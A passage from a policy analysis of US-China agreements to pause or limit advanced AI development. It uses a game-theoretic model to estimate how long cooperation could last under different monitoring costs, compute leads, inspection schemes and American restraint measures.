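An agreement needs more monitoring when the rival depends little on American work, because such a rival catches up faster. If China had as much compute as the United States and closed a six-month lag in 4.4 months without diffusion, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's original cost, the two countries couldn't reach an agreement, but at half that cost they could at least start one.

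If the two countries' models were equally good, either country could move ahead on the first day of cheating, so an agreement would be possible only if a small lead weren't decisive. If a decisive lead were as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would bring at the start, the countries could sustain cooperation until month 12.4, but if 6 months' worth were enough, they could never sustain it.

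This supports part of Bessent's argument, because a lead gives the United States time to discover cheating and respond. The lead may not need to be very long. Parrack estimates that the United States has a 3.5-fold advantage in compute. With that advantage, Gan's formula for a follower that gets nothing from diffusion implies that an agreement would need a lead of about five months to start. The current lead of four to eight months is around that level.

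But a lead can also make the agreement less attractive to China. If American strength meant that the United States would hold 55 percent of strategic control after either a race or a joint pause, China would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating. Cooperation would then be supportable only until month 10.8 rather than month 18.9, and at 60 percent only until month 2.9. If China expected to hold 55 percent instead, cooperation would be supportable until month 25.7.

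Together, these results suggest that the United States should use its lead to gain time to respond while offering China a fair share of what follows. The Chinese commentators who objected to Amodei's essay instead expected an arrangement meant to keep China behind.

### The AI 2040 plan

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes an agreement much more ambitious than the protocol Bessent mentioned. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue to develop AI until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and then pause for five years. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to inspection.

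The main objection is that a five-year pause may last longer than the two countries can enforce it. Five years is more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would have about a thousand times as much at the end of the pause as at the beginning, so a cheater could move ahead very quickly.

Inspections that find almost every chip would weaken this objection. Gan's cheater secretly runs its whole normal program, while the scenario allows for hidden chips equal to only 1.5 percent of the total. By the square-root rule, a project with 1.5 percent of a country's research compute would work at about 12 percent of the usual speed. But a country could also expel the inspectors and use all its declared chips openly. The other side would know at once, but after several years of chip growth it would have little time to restart.

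The two countries could strengthen the agreement by requiring both to do equal safety research. In Gan's example, this lowers the risk during the pause enough to extend cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5. It also addresses a Chinese concern, since the agreement would then give both countries something besides a frozen American lead. Cooperation would still end well short of five years, so the plan would also need much cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips.

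### Demonstrating restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States should keep developing AI but try to convince other countries that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. It could begin doing this without an agreement. The aim is to make a preventive attack less likely. Patell and Guest note that fear of such a threat could also push foreign governments into reckless AI development.

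The United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow, or change who can authorize the military use of AI. More speculative measures would make an attack on another country's survival difficult or impossible, so that China wouldn't have to rely on American good intentions.

This isn't a pause, and American companies could go on racing one another. But it could make a pause easier to negotiate. Suppose that credible restraint on both sides reduced the value of full strategic control in Gan's game from 4 to 3. Cheating would be less tempting, and cooperation would be supportable until about month 30 instead of 18.9. (If the value fell below about 2.7, neither country would bother to restart after catching a cheater, so the threat that deters cheating would disappear.)

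The main objection is that a promise made today may mean little once the United States is far more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. An aggressive government could act restrained until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word, because it would gain far more than it lost in reputation. A later president might also want different things, or the same officials might change their minds once they had such power. American voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a rival.

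Patell and Guest accept that it would be very hard to reassure a country that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage. They think partial reassurance could be enough in practice, because China can't be sure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it or that it would last. But even partial reassurance requires American officials to be consistent. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", which gives China little reason to expect restraint from the winner.
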